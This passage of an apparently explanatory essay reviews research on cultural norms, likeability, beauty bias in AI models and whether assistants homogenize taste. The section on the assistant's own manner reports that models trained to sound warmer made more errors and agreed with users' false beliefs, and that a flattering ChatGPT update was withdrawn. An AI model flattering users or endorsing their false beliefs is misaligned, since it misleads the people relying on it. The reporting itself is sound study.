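The models exaggerate differences between scenarios, so a tendency to avoid extreme numbers can't explain the results. Eriksson and colleagues leave three other explanations open: the models may have little information about particular societies, the prompts may not have drawn out all the information they have, or the models may be bad at turning it into numbers.

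The improvement with local languages suggests that English prompts miss some of what the models know. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz's finding that models can infer a user's culture and then fail to use that inference suggests the same. But other changes to the prompt helped little. Compression remained when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, and when they used a scale from 0 to 100. Asking GPT-5 about university students, who made up most of the survey's samples, raised its correlation with students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

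Trouble with numbers can't be the whole explanation. It could make a model underestimate every difference between societies, but it wouldn't usually make the model rank the societies in the wrong order. Researchers could test this by asking the model which of two societies is more accepting of a behaviour, without using numbers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the study. These won't necessarily do better, since GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5. However, GPT-5.4 answered without the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5 used.

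### Advice instead of ratings

People who want help with a social problem usually describe it at length and expect advice. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme in which a panel of guests advises listeners. In one dilemma, a woman keeps finding out that her partner has been seeing his former girlfriend, but only when she asks.

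The researchers used AI models to extract every suggestion from the panel's advice and from the tested model's, and to match the suggestions that meant the same thing. One of their two measures is

$$\text{SAA} = \frac{\text{matching suggestions with the same verdict}}{\text{the model's suggestions} + \text{the panel's suggestions}}$$

The other measure is the share of suggestions made by both on which their verdicts agreed, meaning that both recommended the action or both warned against it.

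Agreement with the panels varied by topic and was higher for quarrels between neighbours and problems in shared homes. Of the six models tested, a small model from the French company Mistral had the highest agreement, ahead of GPT-5 and a larger Mistral model.

That ranking may partly reflect how many suggestions each model made. Suppose the panel makes 8 suggestions. A model that makes 4, of which 3 match, scores 3/(8 + 4), or 0.25. A model that makes 12, of which 4 match, scores 4/(8 + 12), or 0.20, although it found more of the panel's ideas. One of the six models, Gemma 3, also did the matching, so it helped grade its own answers.

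The panels are also an imperfect sample of Danish opinion. Many of the guests are celebrities or politicians, who may avoid saying anything controversial on air, and the producers may choose dilemmas because they are entertaining. A model's advice could differ from the panel's and still be acceptable to most Danes.

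## What makes a person likeable, and how models infer it

Someone can follow every local norm and still be hard to like. Likeability is a person's tendency to be liked by those who meet them, so a claim about it, like a beauty score, needs a reference population. For example, a man's workmates may enjoy his teasing while his in-laws find it tiresome.

Popularity differs from likeability because in schools it often means a reputation for high status. Cillessen and Mayeux (2004) followed 905 American children from about age 10 to 14. As the children grew older, those who spread rumours and excluded others were increasingly likely to be seen as popular, but their classmates tended to dislike them. Likeability also differs from moral goodness, since people can enjoy a swindler's company until they find him out, or admire an honest tax inspector but avoid her company.

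Likeability overlaps with attractiveness but seems more closely related to trustworthiness. In *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (2017), Sasson, Faso and colleagues had American students rate strangers from brief recordings, photographs or transcripts. For the 20 strangers who weren't autistic, average likeability correlated at 0.61 with attractiveness, 0.71 with intelligence and 0.88 with trustworthiness.

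### Words for likeable people

In 1968 the American psychologist Norman Anderson published ratings of 555 words for personality traits. He had asked 100 students to rate how much they would like a person with each trait, from 0 to 6. "Sincere" came first, at 5.73, followed by "honest", "understanding", "loyal" and "truthful". "Liar" came last, at 0.26, just below "phony".

English speakers still rank honesty very high. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) reproduces newer ratings of how positive or negative trait words are. Among its 50 positive words, "honest" and "loving" tie for first at 2.58, ahead of "trustworthy" (2.49), "kind" (2.42) and "confident" (2.06).

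Surveys in other countries support the traits at the top of Anderson's list better than their exact order. In the 1980s, David Buss and his colleagues asked people in 37 cultures to rank qualities they wanted in a husband or wife, and "kind and understanding" came first overall. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found that people in most countries ranked benevolence at or near the top of their values. Benevolence includes being helpful, honest and loyal to those close to them. Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives and returning favours. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, people judged the behaviour good.

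Kindness and trustworthiness are the traits most likely to be valued everywhere. But Hume warned that people who use the same words of praise may apply them differently. They can all value sincerity and still disagree about whether a guest who says the soup is too salty is being sincere or rude. To find out how much standards differ, researchers have to show people specific behavior and ask them to judge it.

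### Smiling

*Be Careful Where You Smile* (Krys, Vauclair and colleagues, 2015) examined how smiling affects judgements of intelligence and honesty, using answers from 4,519 people, mostly students, in 44 cultures. Each participant rated photographs of eight people, four smiling and four not, on words such as "smart", "stupid", "honest" and "false". The people who smiled in one half of the questionnaires had neutral faces in the other half, so differences between individual faces could not explain the results.

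The table gives the effect of a smile as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. A positive number means people rated smiling faces higher.

| Raters from | Effect on intelligence | Effect on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| China | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| United States | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Russia | −0.28 | 0.21 |
| Iran | −0.40 | 0.09 |
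| Japan | −0.41 | 0.47 |

Smiling made people look more intelligent in 18 cultures and less intelligent in 6, with no clear difference in the other 20. It made them look more honest in 37 of the 44. China and Japan differed sharply on intelligence, as did Germany and France, so a contrast between East and West can't explain the results.

Krys and colleagues predicted that smiling people would look less intelligent in societies low in "uncertainty avoidance", which have fewer rules and routines to make life predictable. Someone who looks confident when nobody can know what will happen may seem foolish. The data supported this prediction, with a correlation of 0.63. They also predicted that corruption would make people trust smiles less, and smiling did less to make people look honest in countries with more corruption. These are correlations between countries, so something else that varies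 with corruption could be responsible.

None of the eight people in the photographs was East Asian. A Japanese student who thought a smiling foreigner looked less intelligent might judge a smiling Japanese person differently. The ratings also don't measure liking directly. If Japanese students cared more about honesty than intelligence, as the Americans in Anderson's study did, they might have liked the smiling strangers more.

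People from different cultures also smile differently. According to *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles*, Canadians who pose a smile typically crinkle the skin around their eyes, while Gabonese people don't. Chinese participants paid attention to the crinkles only when judging French-Canadian smiles. Someone who treats crinkled eyes as proof of sincerity may therefore misjudge a friendly person from Gabon.

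### Excitement, calm and modesty

The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes the emotions people feel from those they would like to feel. In 2006 she, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung found that European American students wanted to feel excited and enthusiastic more than Hong Kong Chinese students did, while the Hong Kong students valued calm more. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how the students actually felt.

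The emotions that a culture values seem to affect how people present themselves. In 2016 Tsai and her colleagues compared official photographs of leaders from ten countries. In countries where students valued excitement more, leaders more often had broad, open smiles. The photographs can't show that citizens liked these leaders more, but politicians and their staff presumably choose portraits they expect people to like.

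In a 1982 Japanese study, Yoshida, Kojo and Kaku told schoolchildren about a classmate who had done very well at sport and spoke about it either modestly or boastfully. Children in all three grades studied thought the modest classmate was nicer. The youngest, in second grade, took the boast at face value and judged the boaster more able, but the fifth-graders judged the modest child more able, apparently because they had learned to interpret modesty as a sign of ability.

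Americans dislike boasting too, but they don't judge men and women equally for it. Laurie Rudman (1998) found that self-promotion made women seem more competent but could make them less likeable, a penalty that men largely escaped. Advice to "sell yourself" in an interview may therefore suit American men better than American women, and suit both better than candidates in Japan.

### Disliked within seconds

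Sasson and colleagues show that observers can quickly reject someone whose manner is unusual. In their first experiment, 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults, similar in age and IQ, recorded a mock audition for a television show. Students saw or heard ten seconds of each audition, saw a still image, or read a transcript. Nobody told the students that some speakers were autistic.

Students gave autistic people an average score of 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 3, and non-autistic people 1.76. They found the autistic people less likeable and less attractive, and were less willing to talk to them. The largest difference was in awkwardness, at 2.96 standard deviations. But the students considered both groups about equally trustworthy and intelligent, and the overall difference became small and statistically unclear when they read transcripts. The students seem to have objected more to how autistic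 people looked and sounded than to what they said.

A second experiment used ten photographs of each person, taken during a conversation. Ratings didn't improve as students saw more photographs. Looking at ten photographs isn't the same as getting to know someone, though, so acquaintance could still affect ratings. Transcripts don't always remove the difference. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* describes research in which children aged 6 to 9 were less keen to befriend autistic children even when they knew only what those children had said.

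Observers rate autistic people somewhat more favourably when told they are autistic. But according to *Participants Over-Estimate How Helpful They Are in a Two-Player Game Scenario*, observers who knew the diagnosis still rated autistic people lower than non-autistic people whom researchers had falsely labelled autistic, so they were still marking people down for an autistic manner.

### Does the failure run both ways?

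The British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argues that psychologists have blamed only autistic people for misunderstandings between them and non-autistic people. *The social self* quotes his description of this "double empathy problem" as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)". On this view, non-autistic people also misread autistic people, and two autistic people should often get on well.

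In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) put 143 adults into 36 small groups and gave each group five minutes to build a tower. All-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than mixed groups did. *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that non-autistic pairs felt more rapport when they looked at each other and made encouraging noises such as "mm-hm", while autistic pairs felt more rapport when they did less of this.

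The best-known experiment has not replicated well. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and her colleagues arranged 72 people in chains, in which each person passed a story on to the next. Chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost details fastest. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people at three universities and found no clear difference in accuracy between mixed and matched chains. For a factual passage, the data were 125 times as likely under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it. For a fictional story, they were about 8 times as likely, though autistic chains lost details slightly faster than non-autistic ones. People in non-autistic chains also reported higher rapport.

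The claim that mismatched people can't communicate is therefore weak. It is better supported that liking depends on who is judging, although mixed groups may reduce rapport mainly for autistic people. In the tower-building groups, autistic people felt less rapport when non-autistic people were present, while non-autistic people felt about the same in either kind of group.

Autistic people may try to hide their differences to be liked. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* cites research linking this camouflage with anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. Sasson and colleagues suggest teaching other people to accept unusual manners instead of relying only on training for autistic people.

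### The halo effect in people

The halo effect is the tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities. In the classic experiment, Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972) showed photographs to 60 students in Minnesota. The students expected the better-looking people to have nicer personalities, better jobs and happier marriages, but not to be better parents.

People credit attractive people with some good qualities more than others. When Alice Eagly and her colleagues combined the existing studies in 1991, they found that the effect was largest for social skill and close to zero for integrity and concern for others. Wheeler and Kim (1997) found that students in Korea did credit attractive people with both. People may mainly associate attractiveness with the qualities their own society values.

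Batres and Shiramizu (2022) found that in all eleven world regions they studied, faces rated more attractive were also rated more confident, intelligent, responsible, sociable and trustworthy. These correlations between panels' average ratings can't show that attractiveness caused the other ratings, because a relaxed expression might make someone look both prettier and kinder.

### The halo effect in models

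*Beauty and the Bias* isolated the effect of a person's looks on models' judgments by using photographs of 462 people with and without a beauty filter. Human raters had found 96% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. The researchers asked seven open multimodal models to choose one word from pairs such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", and varied the order of the options.

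For 33 pairs with a clearly positive and a clearly negative word, the filter changed a model's answers significantly in 92.6% of cases on average, nearly always toward the positive word. That percentage doesn't measure how large the changes were. The next table averages the seven models' results for six of the pairs.

| Positive choice | Chosen for original photo | Chosen for filtered photo | Change in percentage points |
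|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (or insecure) | 45% | 80% | 35 |
| Professional (or amateur) | 35% | 65% | 30 |
| Friendly (or hostile) | 60% | 80% | 21 |
| Trustworthy (or untrustworthy) | 63% | 79% | 16 |
| Gentle (or harsh) | 61% | 70% | 8 |
| Honest (or sleazy) | 77% | 81% | 4 |

The pattern is close to the one Eagly found in people, with large effects on apparent social skill and small ones on honesty. Models trained on people's captions and stories could easily have learned the same associations. In all seven models, the filter affected judgments of women more than judgments of men.

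The researchers chose about a dozen of the 33 word pairs because one word in each was closely associated with beauty or ugliness, so a random selection of traits would probably have shown a smaller effect. Beauty filters also make people look younger, which may account for part of the change. The models had to choose one of two words, whereas an ordinary assistant might answer that nobody can tell such traits from a photograph.

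### Clothes, age and weight

Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, tried to find out which visible details matter. They generated 500 faces and edited each one in about 50 ways, changing only one thing at a time, such as the hair, glasses or clothes. Six open models then made 25 judgments of each picture, including whether the person was likeable. If *φ* is the share of answers in which a model chose the favourable word, the effect of an edit is

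$$\Delta = \varphi(\text{edited picture}) - \varphi(\text{original picture})$$

About 15 of the 34 edits in the final analysis accounted for nearly 80% of the total effect, and clothes mattered most. Smart casual clothes raised the share of favourable answers by 0.08 for young people and 0.17 for old people. Worn-out clothes lowered it by 0.18 for thin people and 0.14 for obese people. Some of these changes may have come from the framing, because the pictures that showed clothes included the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders.

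The models were also less favourable to old and obese people before any edits. The share of favourable answers varied more between age groups (standard deviation 0.075) and body types (0.069) than between ethnic groups (0.038) or between men and women (0.030).

The edits most affected how stylish (0.24) or wealthy (0.11) a person seemed. Their average effect on judgments of honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness was close to zero. The beauty filter had a larger effect on how trustworthy people seemed, perhaps because it changed the whole face. Google's Gemma 4 reacted less strongly than the older Gemma 3, but largely to the same things.

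### Skin tone

Malik and colleagues asked five small open models about 100 traits, using 5,010 photographs and five wordings of each question. Their bias score counts the traits for which a model's answers differed significantly between groups, averaged over sex, race, age and skin tone. The models scored between 98 and 100 out of 100.

These scores look worse than they are. A trait counts if any one of the five wordings gives a significant result at the 5% level. If the wordings gave independent results, a model with no bias at all would fail on a given trait with a probability of

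$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

and would score about 23, not 0. With thousands of photographs, even tiny differences also become significant. A score of 98 is strong evidence that differences exist, but it doesn't measure their size.

For people with the three darkest of ten skin tones, the models were more likely than average to answer yes to most of the negative traits, usually over 80% of them. The main exception was BLIP-2, at 10% for the darkest tone. People with the lightest tone also did poorly, scoring above average on only 2% to 16% of positive traits, while people in the middle of the scale did best.

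Smiles could explain some of this, because the researchers had no record of people's expressions. The photographs also came from two collections whose results sometimes conflict. For 86% of the positive traits, Google's PaliGemma 2 was more likely than average to attribute the trait to Black people in one collection. In the other, the figure for people with the darkest skin tone was only 24%. Editing skin tone in the same photographs, as Kolli and colleagues did with clothes, would make the cause clearer.

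None of these three studies named a culture in its questions, so they can't show whether a model would judge a person differently when answering for someone in Seoul or Lagos. They also used still pictures, so they can't show whether a model assessing recorded job interviews would react to autistic people's voice and movement as negatively as observers do.

### The assistant's own manner

Companies also train assistants to be likeable themselves. Evaluators tend to prefer friendly replies, so many assistants praise the question, express sympathy and offer more help at the end. This is risky by Anderson's list, because his students liked warmth but liked sincerity more, and they ranked "phony" second to last.

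Warmth can also reduce accuracy. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer, and the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the task. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. A user may find such an assistant kind without noticing that it is less trustworthy.

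Users disagree about how much warmth they want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after people complained that it flattered them. That August, many users complained that GPT-5 was too cold, and OpenAI made it warmer. These complaints don't show whether tastes differ by country.

Some evidence suggests that people in different cultures want different relationships with AI. Xiao Ge and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese respondents cared more than European Americans about feeling connected to AI and less about controlling it. Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) found that East Asian participants expected to enjoy talking to a social chatbot more than Western participants did. Neither result shows which conversational style people prefer, since someone who wants a close relationship with an assistant may still dislike exclamation marks.

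There is little direct evidence on how an assistant's manner affects whether people in different cultures like it. Researchers could show users in several countries the same answer, in their own language, in excited, calm and plain styles, and ask which assistant they liked and which they trusted. If Tsai's findings carry over to chatbots, users in Hong Kong should like the calm version more than Americans do.

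## The argument that assistants impose a single ideal

Many critics fear that AI will lead people everywhere to admire the same looks and manners. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI models have a default ideal of how people should look or behave.
2. Very many people consult a few models, and these largely agree with one another.
3. What the models say and draw changes what people believe, want or produce.
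4. The resulting loss of variety is bad.

Critics conclude that assistants impose a single ideal on the world, and that this is wrong. They fear homogenization, a loss of variety in what people believe, like or produce. A default could cause this only if it changed people, so their argument depends mainly on evidence that models do change people.

### One default and a few models

Image generators come closest to having a default ideal, since most draw young, light-skinned, good-looking people unless the request rules this out. They also tend to draw lean bodies. The University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025) describes 300 pictures from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, in which athletes were especially likely to have very little body fat.

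The defaults are less uniform than "a single ideal" suggests. When Balestrio asked two image generators for "a person" and similar subjects, Gemini mostly drew women and GPT mostly drew men. Chatbots' default answers about manners usually resembled their own estimates of American norms, but those estimates were often wrong. A default also isn't necessarily an ideal. Someone who asks for a picture of a pharmacist and gets a beautiful pharmacist hasn't been told how pharmacists should look, though she may still compare herself with the picture.

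There is good evidence that a few models reach many people. Grandas and colleagues tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok because these were the four general-purpose AI products with the most monthly users. All but Grok ranked faces in much the same order.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar agreement in what models write. Its researchers gave 25 models the same open-ended requests. For each request, they collected 50 answers from every model and picked out the 50 most similar answers overall. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. On average, they came from about eight models. When the request was for a metaphor about time, the researchers reported two main groups of answers, which compared time to a river or a weaver.

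Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about time. Of 750 answers, 80.5% mentioned a river and only 13.6% a weaver, fewer than mentioned a sculptor or a pickpocket. The researchers also calculated the effective number of comparisons,

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of each comparison. Two equally common comparisons would give an *N* of 2. The result was 6.2 for all the answers, but some answers listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, it was 1.9. This corrects the original description without helping the models much, because one dominant answer is closer to a single ideal than two would be.

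A more serious criticism concerns the measure of similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a score above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8, simply because they answered the same request. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be, so the results can't show that models' answers are more alike than people's.

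### Indian writers and Western suggestions

The most relevant experiment on culture tested writing suggestions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each person wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey text as they typed and could accept one by pressing Tab. For Indian writers, the first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

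The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. They also tested how well a program could predict a writer's country from a text.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of an Indian and an American text | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program's accuracy in guessing the country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
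| Program's accuracy in guessing the country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who wrote about Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indians who wrote about sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

The suggestions moved Indians towards the Americans' unaided style more than they moved Americans towards the Indians' style, though both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations). Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because the suggestions did not clearly reduce the Indians' errors. Descriptions of Indian customs also became vaguer. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while another who had them wrote about sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

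The evidence that the suggestions changed what Indians wanted is much weaker. If three of the 60 Indians were going to choose sushi anyway, chance alone would put all three in the larger group, the one with suggestions, about 21% of the time. Nobody asked the participants later whether they had come to like sushi. The texts also became more alike partly because the same model, GPT-4o, supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. The results probably look more certain than they are, because the researchers compared thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people.

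### Whether the effects last

Other experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six results from 1,017 participants. Ideas people produced with AI were less varied than those produced without it, by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The six results differed widely, so this average is a poor guide to any particular task.

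AI may benefit each person who uses it while making their work more alike. *Technohybridism* (2026) mentions an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser gave some writers ideas from AI. Raters found these writers' stories more creative than those written without AI ideas, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

People who use similar wording may still think differently. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied the code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. The wording of the code had become more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that people's approaches to the problems had. Two Indians who accept "rich flavors" as a description of biryani may likewise disagree about how to cook it.

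Few researchers have checked what happens after people stop using AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran a seven-day experiment with 61 students and surveyed them 30 days later. ChatGPT made the students' ideas more creative, but this advantage disappeared when they worked without it, while their ideas remained more alike. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found more recovery within a single session, as people who kept working with AI moved away from its first suggestions and regained much, but not all, of the lost variety.

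Some arithmetic shows why duration matters so much. Suppose that a person's ideal is *x*, the model's default is *m*, and one session moves the ideal a fraction *w* of the way towards the default:

$$x' = (1-w)x + wm$$

In an invented example, people in two countries have average ideal BMIs of 22 and 27, the default is 19 and *w* is 0.2. After one session, the averages become 21.4 and 25.4, so the gap between the countries shrinks from 5 to 4. If the change lasts and people have ten such sessions, the gap shrinks to 5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.5. If their ideals recover between sessions, the gap keeps returning to 5. A one-day experiment could therefore produce the same result whether the countries' ideals end up nearly identical or don't change in any lasting way.

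There is less evidence about beliefs than about writing. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which *Technohybridism* also describes, people wrote with a model that the researchers had set up to favour one side of a debate. Both their arguments and the opinions they reported afterwards moved towards that side. But a beauty default usually comes with no argument for it. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites a finding closer to likeability: during a conversation, people's descriptions of their own personality can move towards the personality a chatbot displays, with larger shifts in longer conversations.

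### Pictures and body image

Experiments with pictures are more relevant to beauty, but most measure how people feel about their own bodies, not whom they find beautiful.

In an experiment reported in *Filtering Trust* (2026), 296 women looked at ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. The women were less satisfied with their bodies afterwards, whether or not the researchers had told them about AI's role. A label saying "made with AI" may therefore offer little protection. But every participant saw AI-generated pictures, so the experiment can't show whether photographs of real women would have had the same effect.

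Dolan (2026), in *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood*, describes a study in which more than 300 women saw matched photos of human or AI-generated influencers. The two kinds seemed to have similar negative effects. Kaplan (2025), in *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, assigned 125 students to view pictures of celebrities, AI-generated celebrities, travel scenes or AI-generated travel scenes, and found no significant differences. With only about 30 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

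An improved picture of oneself may do more harm than a picture of a stranger. PsyPost describes an experiment in which some participants used a slimming filter on their own image, others watched a video of someone else using it, and the rest tinted their own image blue. According to Young, using the filter had stronger effects than watching the video, and users developed 11% stronger anti-fat attitudes.

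Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, found only eight studies on digitally altered images of oneself that met their criteria. None directly measured whether people appreciated their own bodies. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* reports that Mexican children with high exposure to generative AI had lower average body satisfaction than those with low exposure (2.1 compared with 3.0). However, children who already disliked their looks may have been more interested in such tools.

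Ordinary photographs can change what people consider a normal body. *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception* cites experiments in which people who had seen photographs of obese men were more likely to judge an overweight man's weight normal and healthy. *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception* reports two experiments in which 186 women did a 15-minute memory task with photographs of women's bodies. Those who saw normal-weight or overweight bodies were more satisfied with their own size afterwards than those who saw underweight bodies. A varied default might therefore make some people happier with their looks.

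Longer exposure has had mixed results. PsyPost describes an experiment in which looking at pictures of bodies for a week changed how women judged other women's size but not how satisfied they were with their own. But when asked to design the body they would most like to have, women who had seen underweight bodies tended to make it thinner.

The argument lacks direct evidence on its most important points. No experiment seems to have tested whether months of using an assistant change which faces people find beautiful, whether being told by an assistant that a behaviour is normal changes what people think of it, or how people react to a beauty score from AI. The hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues shows that generated faces can lower people's ratings of real candidates. Dislike of AI pictures probably doesn't explain this, because candidates with generated faces got slightly higher ratings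 than those with real ones. But the experiment lasted one session, and participants judged suitability for a job, not beauty.

### Three harms

A loss of variety is not always bad, and hardly anyone regrets that people no longer admire bound feet. Critics therefore need to say whom the loss would harm, and they usually have three harms in mind.

One concern is harm to the people an ideal excludes, who may lose jobs, partners or peace of mind. This harm can occur even when people don't share a single ideal. The programs that Alvero and colleagues used disagreed about which group's generated faces looked best, but all of them ranked the "Nigerian" faces last. The harm can also occur without any loss of variety. If people everywhere had always disliked scars, the woman with the scar would still suffer from their dislike.

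Another possible harm is that local standards disappear. The grandchildren of an Aka man who was proud of his pointed teeth might think such teeth look damaged and be puzzled by old songs that praise them. But a standard has no welfare of its own, so whether its loss is bad depends on how it affected the people who lived with it, including those who could never meet it.

The remaining harm is to people's freedom to form their own taste. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that someone who simply follows custom gets no practice in working out what she wants. People may not notice this harm. *The convergence paradox* points out that sameness is a property of a group, so its members can all feel distinctive while their tastes become more alike.

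These concerns can conflict. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that trade in culture makes countries more alike but gives each person more to choose from. A thin girl in a village where everyone admires fat women may be glad to learn that people elsewhere have other standards. An assistant that told her so would weaken the local standard and increase her freedom. But if it persuaded the whole village to admire thin women instead, her heavier sister would have as little freedom as the girl had before.

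### What defenders of assistants can say

Film, advertising and social media spread narrow ideals long before AI, and television seems to have changed tastes in Nicaragua. Researchers disagree about how much such media harm people. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?* cites a review of more than 200 studies in which media had a negligible overall effect on women's body satisfaction (*r* = 0.07), but a larger one among women who were already dissatisfied (*r* = 0.26). *Gender differences in gaze patterns to Instagram influencer body parts* cites an analysis of 77 studies in which the effects on women were larger, at about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. If AI works like older media, it may have little effect on most users and a considerably larger effect on those who already dislike their bodies.

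AI may also copy other media's beauty ideals more than it shapes them. In Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), the psychologist Katy Bruchmann says that when very thin celebrities become the ideal, virtual influencers will emulate them. This weakens the claim that AI is the source of the ideal. AI can still be faulted for spreading the ideal further, and unlike a magazine, it can show each reader an improved version of her own face.

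Users have some control, because they can name a culture, ask for several answers or try another model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. But people rarely ask for alternatives to a default they haven't noticed. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested a tool that shows writers how common an AI's suggestions are. One of the 16 participants said, "I never thought about consensus before."

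Another model may give much the same answer, and some software doesn't let users choose a model. People using autocomplete usually can't tell the model where they come from. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the first public figure that autocomplete suggested to an Indian writer was never the one the writer finally chose.

An assistant's default standard can also be fairer than the opinions of people around the user. Compared with human raters, chatbots gave men's and women's faces more similar scores and rated Black faces higher relative to white ones. Someone whom local opinion treats badly might reasonably prefer the chatbot's opinion. This is a good defence of those ratings but not of image generators, which improved white people's looks more than Black people's.

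Some defenders go further and argue that one worldwide standard would be better than a cruel local one. An assistant that had persuaded Chinese families to stop admiring tiny feet might have spared many girls great pain. But people can object to breaking children's feet even if they admire small ones, so the argument supports a uniform standard about harm, not a uniform ideal of beauty. A uniform ideal could also be cruel if people had to starve themselves to meet it.

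### One ideal for each country

Critics of a single ideal often want assistants to adapt to each user's culture, but this can also stereotype people by treating everyone in a country as if they had the same taste. Japanese adults under 40 agreed with those over 40 about faces barely more than Japanese adults agreed with American adults, so an assistant that gave every Japanese user "the Japanese ideal" would be wrong about many of them.

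Suppose that, in the invented BMI example, the assistant moves each person's ideal a fifth of the way towards the average in her own country, instead of towards one default. The two averages stay at 22 and 27, so the gap between the countries doesn't change. But ideals within each country become more alike, and their standard deviation falls by 20%. Researchers who compared only the averages would miss this homogenization.

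The assistant may also guess wrongly about who the user is and what she wants. A woman who writes in Hindi from Toronto may have moved there partly to get away from her relatives' opinions of her looks.

An assistant that ignores culture still imposes a single ideal, because it falls back on its default. The stereotyping objection applies if the assistant assumes that a user has an Indian taste, but not if it tells her how tastes in India vary by age, region, class and individual.

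### Imposing, nudging and entrenching

To impose a standard on people is to make them live by it whether or not they accept it. Nobody forces users to ask a chatbot about beauty or to believe its answer, and the writers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw. For most ordinary chatbot use, "impose" is therefore too strong. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* uses "value imposition" to describe how training on human feedback can favour the values of the groups that design the models. Developers do choose defaults for millions of people without asking them, but that doesn't force people to adopt those defaults.

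Mill thought public opinion could be harder to escape than many laws, so he would have warned against concluding that people are free just because no law compels them. An ideal that employers, friends and possible partners all enforce can constrain someone who never agreed to it, and AI could add to that pressure.

"Impose" is also accurate when one person uses AI to judge another or alter their picture. A job applicant may not know that her clothes affect how an employer's software rates her. When someone edits a group photo, the program might lighten a friend's skin without her having asked for it.

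Saying that assistants nudge people towards an ideal is a weaker claim than saying they impose one. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as anything in the design of a choice that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or making it much more costly. GPT-4o's grey text fits this definition, since anyone could keep typing. The word often suggests that somebody intended the result, though, and nobody seems to have wanted Indians to write about sushi. To show that assistants nudge people towards an ideal, researchers need only show that people's choices shift while they are using an assistant. They have shown this for writing, but not yet for judgments of beauty or normality.

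AI entrenches an ideal if it makes an existing standard harder to change. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* raises this worry when it describes models' norms as "frozen" in time. Entrenchment could happen even if AI never changed anyone's taste. If generated pictures filled the web and developers trained later models on them, the look of the 2020s might remain the default after people had come to prefer something else. But companies replace their models often, so defaults could also change faster than fashions in films did. Researchers could find out which happens by asking people in several countries every few years whom they find beautiful, and checking whether new models' defaults change with the answers.

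## What an assistant should answer

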